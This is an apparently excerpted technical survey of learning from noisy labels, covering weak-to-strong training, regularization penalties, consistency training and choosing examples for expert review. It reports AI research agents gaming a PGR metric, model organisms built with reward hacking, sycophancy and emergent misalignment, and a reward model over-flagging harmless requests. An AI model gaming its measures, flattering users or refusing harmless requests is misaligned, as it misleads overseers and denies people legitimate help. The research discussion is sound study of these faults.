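One remedy for noisy labels is to put some weakly labelled examples in the strong model's prompt, have it write new labels, and train on those. In one test, the weak model, Falcon 7B, answered questions in the style of a pirate and wrote that John Wayne played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. Given examples of Falcon's answers, GPT-3.5 kept the style but correctly named Paul Newman. This works only when the strong model can already answer the question correctly.

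In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) try to identify those cases by training a classifier to predict whether the strong model knows the answer to a question. They use weak labels only when it probably doesn't. With GPT-2 as the labeller and Qwen-14B as the student, this raised accuracy on science questions from 77.9% to 83.3%, against a ceiling of 93.4%. The gain on yes-or-no reading questions was smaller, from 65.9% to 68.6%, against a ceiling of 89.9%. Three other methods left the student less accurate than GPT-2 on that task. The classifier needs true labels, which Lang and colleagues took from other datasets.

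The highest PGR came from an automated search. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes AI agents searching for better ways to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on labels from a much smaller one. Two human researchers had reached a PGR of 0.23 in seven days. The agents, running Claude, reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. But Anthropic found that the agents gamed the measure in unexpected ways, and according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gains disappeared in production. Calculating PGR requires true labels, so a search that selects methods by PGR uses those labels indirectly.

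### What the trusted labels achieve alone

Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) had raised a similar objection to weak supervision in *Weaker Than You Think*. Many methods that supposedly learned from weak labels alone also used trusted labels to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Zhu and colleagues tested five methods on eight language datasets, whose weak labels often came from simple rules. Without trusted labels, the trained models were barely more accurate than the weak labels themselves. The methods worked when they used trusted labels, but training directly on those labels worked better in almost every case.

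This required few trusted labels. On most of the classification tasks, 10 to 20 examples per class were enough to beat COSINE, one of the best weak-supervision methods. One task, finding names in text, took 400 labelled sentences, but that was only 0.3% of the number of weakly labelled sentences.

Ordinary training on weak labels and then on trusted ones matched or beat the more elaborate methods, even with only five trusted examples per class. But its lead over training on trusted labels alone shrank quickly as the number of trusted labels grew. With 50 trusted examples per class, or 500 trusted sentences for the name-finding tasks, the gain was less than 1% on six of the eight datasets.

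In *Stronger Than You Think*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that existing benchmarks often use overly simple tasks or badly written labelling functions. They offer harder tasks, which have more and rarer classes and require specialist knowledge. Zhu and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test weak labels from large language models, which may be more accurate than those from rules.

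Their results are compatible with those of Mallen and Belrose. In both studies, training on weak labels first helps until there are enough trusted labels for the model to learn the task from those alone. For most of Zhu and colleagues' tasks, 50 trusted labels per class were enough, while the common-sense questions needed about a thousand in total. The developer's 200 reviews cover about 120 correct programs and 80 wrong ones. That would be plenty for sorting news articles by topic, but judging code is probably closer to the harder tasks.

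### Pretraining reward models on public votes

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on a much larger scale, with reward models. It used votes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange as a noisy signal of human preference, pairing replies to the same question and treating the one with more net votes as preferred. The researchers trained models of up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs, then tuned them on one of three smaller datasets. HelpSteer2 has about 7,000 pairs, labelled by trained annotators. UltraFeedback has about 100,000 pairs and RLHFlow about 800,000. The paper describes all three as human preferences, although GPT-4 supplied UltraFeedback's ratings.

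The table shows how often the 72-billion-parameter model picked the better answer, first without and then with the pretraining on votes.

| Test | Tuned on 7,000 pairs | Tuned on 100,000 pairs | Tuned on 800,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct code | 60.8% → 69.3% | 67.3% → 70.2% | 72.2% → 73.5% |
| Correct mathematics | 69.9% → 77.2% | 72.8% → 78.2% | 79.4% → 83.0% |
| Spotting plausible but bad answers | 83.1% → 89.8% | 87.3% → 88.1% | 87.9% → 87.5% |
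| Preferences of chatbot users | 64.8% → 66.7% | 65.1% → 66.9% | 68.1% → 68.9% |

As in the calculation with 50 reviews, the prior mattered most when there was little other data. Pretraining on votes added about 8.5 points on code with 7,000 pairs, but only 1.3 with 800,000. Pretraining the reward model on votes also improved policies trained with GRPO. On Alibaba's internal code benchmark, the policy scored 64.5 with this pretraining and 56.6 without it.

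### Which early mistakes survive

Training on noisy labels can improve a model's internal features even while its outputs contain the labeller's mistakes. Burns and colleagues tested this by using true labels to fit a linear classifier to a model's activations. The classifier was 72% accurate on the original model and 78% accurate on a model they had first trained on weak labels. Training the whole model on true labels gave 82%. In these tests, a small adjustment with trusted labels recovered much of the ability that the weak labels' mistakes had hidden.

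The adjustment depends mostly on examples where the two kinds of label disagree. When Zhu and colleagues varied the share of trusted labels that matched the weak ones, performance was best at about 50% and fell substantially above 70%, probably because labels that agree can reinforce the bias the model has already learned. In the running example, the experts agree with the judge on about 164 of the 200 programs, or 82%. The developer could repeat the 36 disputed programs more often during training, though this would exaggerate how often the judge is wrong.

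Measurements of particular biases are rarer. Early in WorldPM's training on votes, the model was 82% accurate when people had preferred the longer reply and 57% accurate when they had preferred the shorter one. More data raised the lower figure, but the model still relied on length more than the voters did. The main results after tuning adjust for length and formatting, so they don't show how much of this bias remained. The largest model had mixed results on safety, and Wang and colleagues suspect that it kept a tendency to treat harmless requests as harmful.

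Tuning on trusted labels can also remove some of the benefit of pretraining on noisy ones. The largest WorldPM model detected about 90% of plausible but bad answers before tuning and 87.5% after tuning on 800,000 pairs, which is close to the result without pretraining on votes.

Mistakes learned from AI labels can be hard to find. In the TikTok study, classifiers trained on human labels were more than 90% confident in 2–14% of their errors. For classifiers trained on AI labels, the range was 11–30% with one AI labeller and 21–39% with the other. A developer who sends only uncertain cases to experts would therefore miss a larger share of the errors if the classifier was trained on AI labels.

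Test accuracy also doesn't show whether a reward model is safe to train against. Jan Leike, a co-author of the weak-to-strong study, wrote in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* that the team had not yet examined how well such models withstand optimization. A remaining preference for confident comments could reduce accuracy on a fixed test set only slightly and still lead to reward hacking.

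## Noisy signals as penalties and constraints

Tuning on trusted labels can gradually overwrite what a model learned from the judge. To preserve some of the judge's influence throughout training, a developer can instead use it as a regularizer, through a penalty or a limit on the model's predictions for the 9,800 unreviewed programs.

### Matching an average

The developer may not trust any single verdict, but may still be fairly sure that about 60% of the programs are correct. Mann and McCallum (2010), in *Generalized Expectation Criteria for Semi-Supervised Learning with Weakly Labeled Data*, turned this kind of knowledge into a penalty. Their model learns from individual labelled examples and pays a penalty if its average prediction on the unlabelled ones strays from an expected value. If $g$ is the expected share of correct answers and $\bar f_\theta$ is the model's average prediction,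 the loss is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_j),y_j\big) + \lambda\left[g\log\frac{g}{\bar f_\theta} + (1-g)\log\frac{1-g}{1-\bar f_\theta}\right].$$

The term in brackets is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two are the same. Mann and McCallum set $\lambda$ to ten times the number of labelled examples, or 2,000 for the 200 reviews. The penalty is then about 16 for an average prediction of 66% and 622 for one of 90%. For comparison, a model that gives every program a 50% chance has a loss of 139 on the reviews.

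The penalty contains no information about which programs are correct, so a model that gives every program a 60% chance of being correct satisfies it perfectly. Mann and McCallum occasionally found solutions like this in tasks with several classes, and avoided them by sharpening the predictions before averaging. The model has to learn from the labelled examples how to tell correct programs from incorrect ones.

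In two of their experiments, a model divided apartment advertisements and academic citations into fields such as rent or author.

| Labelled examples | Advertisements, labels alone | Advertisements, with penalty | Citations, labels alone | Citations, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2% | 45.7% | 24.9% | 37.3% |
| 10 | 55.9% | 63.0% | 56.1% | 57.9% |
| 100 | 75.8% | 77.1% | 72.7% | 72.0% |

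These results used accurate averages. When Mann and McCallum estimated the averages from the ten labelled examples, the gain on advertisements fell from 7.1 points to 1.6, and the gain on citations disappeared. But the method still worked well despite some large errors. In a task of finding names in text, the most common class made up 84% of the data, and setting its expected share to 61% reduced accuracy only slightly.

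### Agreeing with the judge on most programs

Ganchev, Graça and colleagues (2010), in *Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models*, described a related method that can also use individual verdicts. The developer defines a set $Q$ of acceptable predictions, and training penalizes the model by the KL divergence between its predictions and the nearest ones in $Q$.

The judge is correct on 82% of the programs, so a perfect model would agree with it on 82%. The developer can define $Q$ as the set of predictions whose expected agreement with the judge is at least 82%. Training a model to match the judge would instead push it toward 100% agreement.

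If $p_\theta$ is the model's distribution over possible labels $Y$ and $\phi(Y)$ counts disagreements with the judge, the nearest acceptable distribution is

$$q^*(Y) \propto p_\theta(Y)\,e^{-\mu\,\phi(Y)}.$$

The multiplier $\mu$ is zero if the model already agrees with the judge often enough. Otherwise it is just large enough to satisfy the constraint. Training alternates between computing $q^*$ and moving the model toward it.

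Suppose the model starts by giving every program a 50% chance of being correct. Raising its expected agreement with the judge to 82% requires multiplying the odds in favour of each verdict by 4.6, so passed programs move to 82% and failed ones to 18%. The same multiplier would raise a passed program that started at 5% to only 19%. The constraint therefore has the most influence where the model is unsure, and the model can still disagree with the judge where it is confident.

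Ganchev and colleagues used such a constraint to train a parser for a language with few resources. They transferred grammatical links from another language through automatic word alignments, which contain many errors, so they required only that the parser tend to agree with the transferred links. *Alternating Projections for Learning with Expectation Constraints* (2012) reports that dataset-wide constraints that also depend on input features are very helpful when supervision is scarce. If the reviews show that the judge is unreliable on programs with long, confident comments, the developer can require less agreement with the judge on those programs.

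### When a penalty is a prior

Because the logarithm of a prior acts as a penalty, the most probable parameters given the reviews are those that minimize

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_j),y_j\big) - \frac{1}{n}\log p(\theta),$$

where $\ell$ is the usual logarithmic loss. The prior's weight falls as $1/n$, unlike that of a penalty with a fixed $\lambda$.

The share of correct programs shows the difference. Suppose the developer chooses the estimate $m$ that minimizes the average squared distance from the reviews plus $\lambda(m-0.66)^2$. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the judge has a 20% share of the result:

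$$m = 0.8\times 0.60 + 0.2\times 0.66 = 61.2\%.$$

With 200 reviews, the fixed penalty matches the earlier prior worth 50 reviews. With 2,000 reviews, the prior's share falls to 2.4%, but the penalty holds the estimate at 61.2% however many reviews arrive. Its typical error with 2,000 reviews is 1.5 points, compared with 1.1 for the reviews alone. With only 20 reviews, the penalty is too weak, and its typical error is 8.8 points, compared with 5.3 for the prior.

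The same bias can affect individual predictions. Suppose the judge always passes wrong programs that contain confident comments, and the experts always fail them. If the judge's labels get 20% of the weight in the loss, the model learns to give these programs a 20% chance of being correct. They still rank below correct programs, but above other wrong ones.

Mann and McCallum's penalty also keeps a fixed share of the training objective, because its weight grows with the number of labels. This does no harm if the expected average is accurate.

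Penalties on predictions also differ from ordinary priors because they depend on the unlabelled data. A penalty based on "82% agreement with the judge", for example, is hard to express as a prior over a network's weights. *Bayesian Inference with Posterior Regularization and applications to Infinite Latent SVMs* (2012) combines priors with this kind of penalty by writing Bayes' rule as an optimization problem and adding constraints on the posterior.

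Training on noisy labels first is only loosely a prior. *Patterns for Learning with Side Information* (Jonschkowski, Höfer and Brock, 2015) points out that if the main loss is convex, with a single valley, later training undoes the effect of the starting point. A true prior or a penalty would still affect the answer. The paper also notes that a suitable penalty weight is hard to find when the gradients of the two losses differ greatly in size and change during training.

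### The KL penalty in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning often includes a charge for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. For one prompt, the policy $\pi$ maximizes

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ and $\beta$ sets the size of the charge. To find the best policy, define

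$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and substituting it into the objective cancels the reward terms and leaves

$$\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum is at $\pi = \pi^*$. The formula for $\pi^*$ has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence. It also matches Ganchev and colleagues' formula, with the reward in place of the penalty for disagreements.

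Suppose the reference learned from the judge and the reward comes from experts, who give 1 to a correct program and 0 to a wrong one. If the reference writes correct programs 60% of the time and $\beta$ is 0.5, the reward multiplies the odds of a correct program by $e^2$, or 7.4, and the best policy is correct 92% of the time. If the reference solves a harder problem only once in a thousand attempts, the same reward raises the success rate to 0.7%. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 would raise that rate to 96%.

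The reward can't change habits it doesn't measure. If the judge taught the reference policy to put confident comments in 80% of both its correct and incorrect programs, the best policy still puts them in 80% of its programs.

With a fixed $\beta$, the reference also keeps its influence as more reviews arrive, because they make the estimate of $r$ more precise but don't increase $r/\beta$. To reduce this influence, the developer can lower $\beta$ or periodically replace the reference with the current policy. After two full rounds with the same reward, the original reference has been multiplied by $e^{2r/\beta}$, just as repeated evidence would update a prior. In the example with 60% correct answers, this raises the share of correct answers to about 99%.

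The reference can instead come from trusted examples and the reward from the judge. The KL penalty then limits how far the judge's mistakes can move the policy, but it also limits useful learning.

### The confidence loss

OpenAI's weak-to-strong study used a penalty for a different purpose. The noisy labels remained the target, and an extra term pulled the student toward its own predictions:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\ell\big(f(x),\tilde y\big) + \alpha\,\ell\big(f(x),\hat f(x)\big).$$

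Here $\hat f(x)$ is the student's current prediction rounded to 0 or 1. With the logarithmic loss, this is the same as training on the mixed label $(1-\alpha)\tilde y + \alpha\hat f(x)$. If the judge passes a program that the student predicts is wrong, an $\alpha$ of 0.75 changes the label from 1 to 0.25.

The researchers raised $\alpha$ from zero to its final value over the first fifth of training. They set the rounding threshold so that half the examples in each batch counted as positive, because their tasks had equal numbers of each class. For the 10,000 programs, 60% of each batch would count as positive. Fixing this fraction works much like an expectation constraint and makes it harder for the student to become confident that every program is correct.

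With the smallest labeller and the largest student, the extra term raised the median recovered share of the performance gap from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The student also copied fewer of its labeller's mistakes. Small students did slightly worse with the extra term, so the method seems to need a model whose own predictions are already good. Entropy regularization, an older method that also rewards confident predictions, shows the risk. In Mann and McCallum's experiments with ten labelled citations, it reduced accuracy from 56.1% to 35.2%.

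### Consistency training

A consistency loss penalizes a model for responding differently to versions of an input that should get the same response. For example, a developer could penalize a scorer for judging a program differently with and without its comments. If the scorer judges the version without comments well, this penalty reduces its preference for confident comments. But the loss does not penalize mistakes the scorer makes on both versions, such as overlooking crashes on empty input.

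Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested the effect on 108 "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a particular fault. They started with seven open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and gave them one of four faults:

- Reward hacking, such as writing programs that work only on the known test cases.
- Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, here risky financial advice, leads to broader harmful behaviour.
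- A spurious correlation between the word "ambiance" and positive restaurant reviews.
- Sycophancy, here confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem.

They then applied seven consistency methods. Five generate pseudo-labels from the model's answers, for example by choosing its most confident answer or asking it to revise a draft. The other two train directly on a consistency loss. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) teaches the model to answer a prompt containing a misleading cue as it would without the cue, and activation consistency training (ACT) does the same for the model's internal activations.

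| Fault | Runs in which the fault decreased, all methods | Average change with BCT | Average change with ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −49 points | −55 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −18 points | −17 points |
| Spurious correlation | 50% | −13 points | +10 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +10 points | +19 points |

The large reductions with BCT and ACT may partly reflect damage to the models. Models trained with these methods averaged 26% and 28% on MMLU exam questions, where guessing gives 25%, compared with about 52% for the other methods.

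Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training suppresses faults that vary from one answer to the next and strengthens those that stay the same. The sycophantic answers followed a rigid pattern of validation and praise, while the reward hacks varied widely. But consistency doesn't explain the whole effect, because training models on one of their own answers per prompt, without any selection, also reduced reward hacking by 7 points, and left sycophancy almost unchanged. The effects also depended on the model. Sycophancy rose by 20 points in the base version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but hardly changed in the version that had already had alignment training. In a small test at 70 billion parameters, reward hacking increased in all ten runs.

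Africa and Mani tested what they call label noise by taking the reward-hacking version of the 8-billion-parameter model and replacing half of its consistency labels with another model's answers. Answers from a model of the same size increased the reported reduction in reward hacking from 19.5% to 39.0%. Answers from a stronger 70-billion-parameter model lowered it from 24.9% to 2.4%. The units are unclear, since the stated baseline is only 22.8%, and the paper gives conflicting accounts of which smaller model wrote the labels. The replacement answers were not necessarily less accurate than the originals, so the experiment doesn't show how wrong labels affect consistency training.

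Earlier work found that BCT and ACT reduce sycophancy. Africa and Mani explain that the models in that work usually gave good answers when the prompt contained no misleading cue, so the training spread good behaviour. Their own models were often sycophantic even without the cue. More generally, a regularizer preserves a model's fault when its target, whether a judge, a reference policy or the model's own answers, has the same fault. Trusted labels can counteract this only if they cover the fault and carry enough weight. Africa and Mani used no trusted labels during consistency training, so their results don't show how many would be enough.

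### A penalty or a limit

Instead of choosing a penalty weight, the developer can set a hard limit, such as requiring the model to disagree with the judge on no more than 18% of programs. Ganchev and colleagues show that, in their framework, every limit on how far the model may violate the constraints has a penalty weight that gives the same trained model.

In practice, unlike a fixed penalty, a limit stops affecting training once the model satisfies it. It is also easier to interpret because the developer can estimate the right percentage from the reviews.

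A limit that is too strict forces errors that more reviews can't correct. The judge is wrong about 1,800 of the 10,000 programs, so a model that may disagree with it on only 1,000 must get at least 800 wrong. An average limit also doesn't control which programs the model disagrees on. The model could accept all 1,200 of the judge's wrong passes and disagree instead on programs that the judge got right. With many constraints, it may be impossible to satisfy them all, and Ganchev and colleagues recommend a penalty in that case.

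ABC-Align, the 2026 method that mixes gradients from trusted and judge labels, is close to adding a weighted penalty to a trusted loss, although it adjusts the weight during training. Hard limits alongside a trusted loss seem rare in recent alignment work. The nearest example is multi-view consistency, one of the pseudo-labelling methods that Africa and Mani tested. It keeps an answer for training only if GPT-4o mini judges that it matches the model's answer in at least one other format, such as step-by-step reasoning. Sycophancy decreased in only 22% of runs with this method. An answer that confirms the user's mistake still passes the check if the model also confirms the mistake in another format.

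## Choosing which examples get a trusted label

Trusted labels can correct a fault only if the experts review examples where it appears. Most of the 200 random reviews only confirm that the judge was right. The developer could instead pick programs that are more likely to reveal the judge's mistakes, but those reviews would not be representative of all 10,000 programs.

### Three uses for the same reviews

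The developer needs trusted labels to train the model, to measure the judge's errors and to test the result. Training benefits most from labels on programs that the model would otherwise get wrong. Measuring the judge's errors and testing both require a sample that represents all the programs. The developer must also keep the test programs out of training, because a model can memorize them.

Giving each purpose its own reviews leaves few for each. If the developer sets aside 100 reviews for testing, a measured accuracy near 85% has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so the test can't reliably show that a model with 85% accuracy is better than the judge, which has 82%.

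Using the same reviews for everything causes a different problem. Suppose the judge also gives a confidence level with each verdict, and its confidence is low for 2,000 programs. It is wrong about half of these, passing 600 wrong programs and failing 400 correct ones. It is wrong about only 10% of the other 8,000, passing 600 wrong programs and failing 200 correct ones. If the experts review 160 of the low-confidence verdicts and 40 of the others, they will find about 84 mistakes. That is 42% of the reviews, although the judge's true error rate across all 10,000 programs is 18%.

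### Reweighting a chosen sample

The developer can fix this by recording the probability $\pi(x)$ that each program had of being reviewed, and giving each review a weight of $1/\pi(x)$. An unsure case had an 8% chance, so each review of one stands for 12.5 programs. Any other program had a 0.5% chance, so each review stands for 200. The estimated number of mistakes is then

$$80\times 12.5 + 4\times 200 = 1{,}800,$$

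which is correct.

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, used these weights to extend the debiased estimate of an average to chosen samples:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\tilde y_i + \frac{\xi_i}{\pi(x_i)}\,(y_i-\tilde y_i)\right],$$

where $\xi_i$ is 1 if an expert reviews program $i$ and 0 otherwise. The estimate is unbiased as long as every program has some chance of review. Its variance is

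$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\mathrm{Var}(y) + \mathbb{E}\left[(y-\tilde y)^2\left(\frac{1}{\pi(x)}-1\right)\right]\right),$$

so the costliest mistakes are those on programs that experts were unlikely to review. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the best $\pi(x)$ is proportional to the square root of the judge's error rate on programs like $x$. The table shows the standard error of the estimated share of correct programs.

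| Reviews of unsure cases | Reviews of other programs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (as in a random sample) | 160 | 3.0 points |
| 72 (best) | 128 | 2.8 points |
| 100 | 100 | 2.9 points |
| 160 | 40 | 4.2 points |

The best division barely improves on a random sample. The last one does worse than ignoring the judge and averaging 200 random reviews, which gives an error of 3.5 points. If the experts reviewed only unsure cases, the estimate would stay 4 points too high no matter how many they reviewed.

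Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, found the same problem in post-election survey data. When they trained the predictive model on little data, its uncertainty scores were poor, and using them to choose whom to survey gave less precise estimates than choosing at random. They therefore mix selection by uncertainty score with random sampling, in a proportion that depends on how reliable the scores seem. In the table, the 100–100 division is an equal mix of the 160–40 division and a random sample. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, instead learn a smooth rule that turns uncertainty scores into review probabilities.

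Reweighting is less important for training than for estimating error rates. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) reports that the bias from choosing which examples to label harms simple models such as linear regression, but can help neural networks by acting as a regularizer. A developer might therefore leave out the weights when training a network, but still needs them to estimate error rates from the same reviews.

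### Rules for choosing examples

Mallen and Belrose tested selection by uncertainty in their experiments with weak and trusted labels. After training on weak labels, they bought trusted labels for the examples where the model's predicted probability was closest to 50%. With a budget of $257, this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, a difference within the variation between random seeds. It brought no gain at $1,025 or $4,097. Selecting by uncertainty also slows training, because labelling can't start until the first stage has finished.

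Another way to choose examples is to look for disagreement between labellers. The three independent judges from the earlier example disagree on 5,460 of the 10,000 programs. The merged label is wrong for 24% of these and 3% of the rest, so reviewing a disputed program is about eight times as likely to correct a label as reviewing an undisputed one.

A third approach estimates how much each trusted label would improve the data. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, used a small Qwen model to predict which of two responses a simulated person would prefer. Let $p$ be its probability for the first response, and $\mu$ the average probability from three larger models. The expected squared error of the small model's label is

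$$s = \mu(1-p)^2 + (1-\mu)p^2.$$

When $p$ is 50%, $s$ is 0.25 whatever the larger models predict. When $p$ is 95% but $\mu$ is only 30%, $s$ is 0.63, so this rule can select a label that the small model is confident about. Selecting by that model's uncertainty cannot do this.

Ding and colleagues obtained true labels for 20% of the comparisons and kept the small model's labels for the rest. The scores below are 100 minus the mean squared error (as a percentage), averaged over four groups of simulated people.

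| Selection rule | All people | Worst-served 10% |
|---|---|---|
| No true labels | 81.6 | 77.5 |
| Random | 85.3 | 82.0 |
| Small model's uncertainty | 86.5 | 82.2 |
| Disagreement between larger models | 87.1 | 83.6 |
| Largest expected gain | 90.1 | 87.4 |

They then trained policies with DPO, using a version of the rule that also gave priority to certain people. This recovered 75–86% of the gap between training on the small model's labels and training on true ones, while selecting by uncertainty recovered 40–49%. But the gap was small, and the rule beat BAL-PM, an existing method, by only 0.3 to 0.5 points. The larger models could also have labelled the other 80% of comparisons, which might have reduced the need for careful selection.

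Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, derived the best rule for ranking models on a fixed budget. The probability of buying a label should be proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{variance of the label}\times(\text{its influence on the ranking})^2}{\text{cost}}},$$

with a minimum probability for every pair so that no weight becomes too large. In simulations, this reduced the squared error by only 4–15% compared with random selection, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

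### Choosing what a biased judge labels

The developer can also choose which examples the judge labels. A judge that is accurate on average over random pairs can be biased on a chosen set, because errors that cancelled in the random sample may not cancel in the chosen one.

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, studied this problem, with a separate sample of human labels to help distinguish human preferences from the judge's bias. They model the judge's probability of preferring the first answer as

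$$\sigma\big(X^\top\theta + W^\top a\big),$$

where $X$ contains the differences between the answers that matter to people, $\theta$ their importance, $W$ the features on which the judge departs from human preferences, and $a$ the size of those departures. Suppose the judge favours long answers, and in the chosen pairs the longer answer is usually also the more thorough one. The judge's labels then can't show which quality it is rewarding. With one feature of each kind, the judge's labels provide

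$$A(1-\rho^2)$$

units of information about human preferences, where $A$ is the apparent amount and $\rho^2$ measures how closely the two features overlap in the chosen pairs. Du and colleagues' method, nuisance-adjusted optimal design (NAOD), takes this loss into account when choosing pairs.

The test used votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbot answers. It included 17 AI judges, 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels. NAOD reduced the average overlap from 0.70 to 0.29. The main measure was regret, which reflects how far the resulting policy is from one based on a larger set of human preferences.

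| How pairs were chosen for the judge | Regret (thousandths) | Accuracy in predicting human choices |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels of either kind | 8.86 | 57.8% |
| Uncertainty | 13.42 | 57.1% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.2% |
| Most apparent information | 2.81 | 58.2% |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.3% |

Selection by uncertainty did worse than collecting no labels. The fitting procedure's lack of a regularizer may partly explain this, since adding only the human labels raised regret even further, to 18.25. NAOD's advantage in accuracy over random selection was within statistical error. NAOD also relied on 8,575 earlier comparisons with both human and judge labels, which Du and colleagues did not count in the budget. In simulations with few such comparisons, ignoring the judge's bias when choosing pairs worked better than NAOD, because the estimate of that bias was too poor.

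### Sending examples to people or to AI

A developer may have AI label most of the data and people label the rest. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label every preference pair, trained a reward model on those labels, and ranked the pairs by how strongly the reward model's scores favored the answer GPT-4o preferred. RLTHF keeps the labels at the top of the ranking and automatically reverses those at the bottom. People label pairs ranked just above the reversed ones, where the scores also contradict GPT-4o's label or are nearly equal for the two answers. The process then repeats with a new reward model.

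RLTHF chooses which examples humans label. With human labels for 6% of a dialogue dataset, it raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%, and with 7% of a summary dataset, it raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%. Per human label, accuracy improved 15.9 times as much as with random selection on dialogue and 5.3 times as much on summaries. After DPO training on the dialogue data, the RLTHF policy beat its starting model 58.1% of the time, compared with 52.5% for random selection and 55.7% for training on human labels alone. Xu and colleagues attribute RLTHF's lead over training on human labels alone to its removal of noisy human labels.

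Much of this gain came from how RLTHF used the labels. It repeats each human label several times in the training data and leaves out AI labels that look doubtful. Without these steps, five rounds of targeted labelling raised accuracy on dialogue only from 75.0% to 75.8%, compared with 87.7% with them. The random baseline mixed human labels with AI ones without taking these steps, so its poor results don't show how much the choice of pairs mattered. Automatic reversal is also risky because, if GPT-4o nearly always prefers the longer answer, the reward model may learn that preference and reverse the few labels that correctly favour a shorter one.

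Other systems send difficult cases to a stronger AI judge. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) reports better results from sending DeepSeek-R1 the cases where a reward model is uncertain than from sending it random ones, and suggests sending the most uncertain cases to people. The saving depends on how strong the first judge is. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), a strong first model that sent 10% of cases to a stronger judge reached 90.7% accuracy on LLMBar, a test for judges. Claude Opus alone reached 91.7%, but the combination cost only 15% as much. A weaker first model had to send on 80% of cases to come within a percentage point of Opus.

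The measure of uncertainty matters too. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared ways of deciding which prompts needed a better judgement. Choosing prompts by the margin between a judge's scores captured 5% of the possible gain, while asking the judge for a confidence interval captured 26%. Scoring the same answers repeatedly worked about as well as the confidence interval.

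### Experts who can judge only their own field

Experts can sometimes give a cheaper label than a full verdict. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) developed a method for dividing a budget between true labels and human comparisons of AI outputs. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) considered questions that no single expert can answer. For example, a cardiologist may be unable to identify a patient's illness but still be able to rule out a heart condition.

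In their protocol, each question has $K$ possible answers, each belonging to a different expert's field. The developer picks one of the experts at random and asks whether the answer lies in that expert's field. A yes gives a full label, and a no rules out one option. If the AI's answer is right, it never matches the option ruled out. If it is wrong, it matches with probability $1/(K-1)$. Let $\hat q$ be the share of these questions on which the AI avoids the excluded option. An unbiased estimate of its accuracy is then

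$$\hat A_{\text{weak}} = (K-1)\,\hat q - (K-2).$$

With four options and an accuracy of 80%, the AI avoids the excluded option 93.3% of the time, and the formula gives $3\times 0.933-2=0.8$.

Matching the precision of $n$ full labels takes $\big(1+(K-2)/A\big)\,n$ of these weak labels, where $A$ is the true accuracy. This is 3.5 times as many labels in this example, but 71 times as many with 16 options and an accuracy of 20%.

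Yin and colleagues describe two ways to combine the labels. One averages the separate estimates, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. If $n_o$ is the number of full labels and $n_c$ the number of weak ones, the weight on the full labels is

$$w = \frac{(A+K-2)\,n_o}{A\,n_c+(A+K-2)\,n_o}.$$

Asking about 200 questions with four options should give 50 full labels and 150 weak ones. At 80% accuracy, the full labels get 54% of the weight, and the combined estimate is as precise as one from about 93 full labels. The other method finds the accuracy that makes both sets of results most probable and gives almost the same estimates.

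On a dataset of medical abstracts, adding the weak labels reduced the standard error from 0.96 to 0.73 points. Yin and colleagues also used weak labels to guide an automated search for better AI workflows, which beat manually designed ones on three benchmarks. They generated all the labels from known answers, so these experiments didn't test whether real experts make mistakes or have overlapping fields. The method also needs questions with a fixed set of options. For code, they suggest asking the engineer responsible for each component whether a bug comes from it.

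### Mistakes that every labeller makes confidently

Selecting examples by uncertainty or disagreement misses mistakes that every labeller makes confidently. Ding and colleagues' rule has the same weakness. If all four models give the wrong response a 95% chance of being preferred, $s$ is only 0.05, a fifth of its value at 50%. Such mistakes would be rare if judges erred independently, but Kohli's panel made many.

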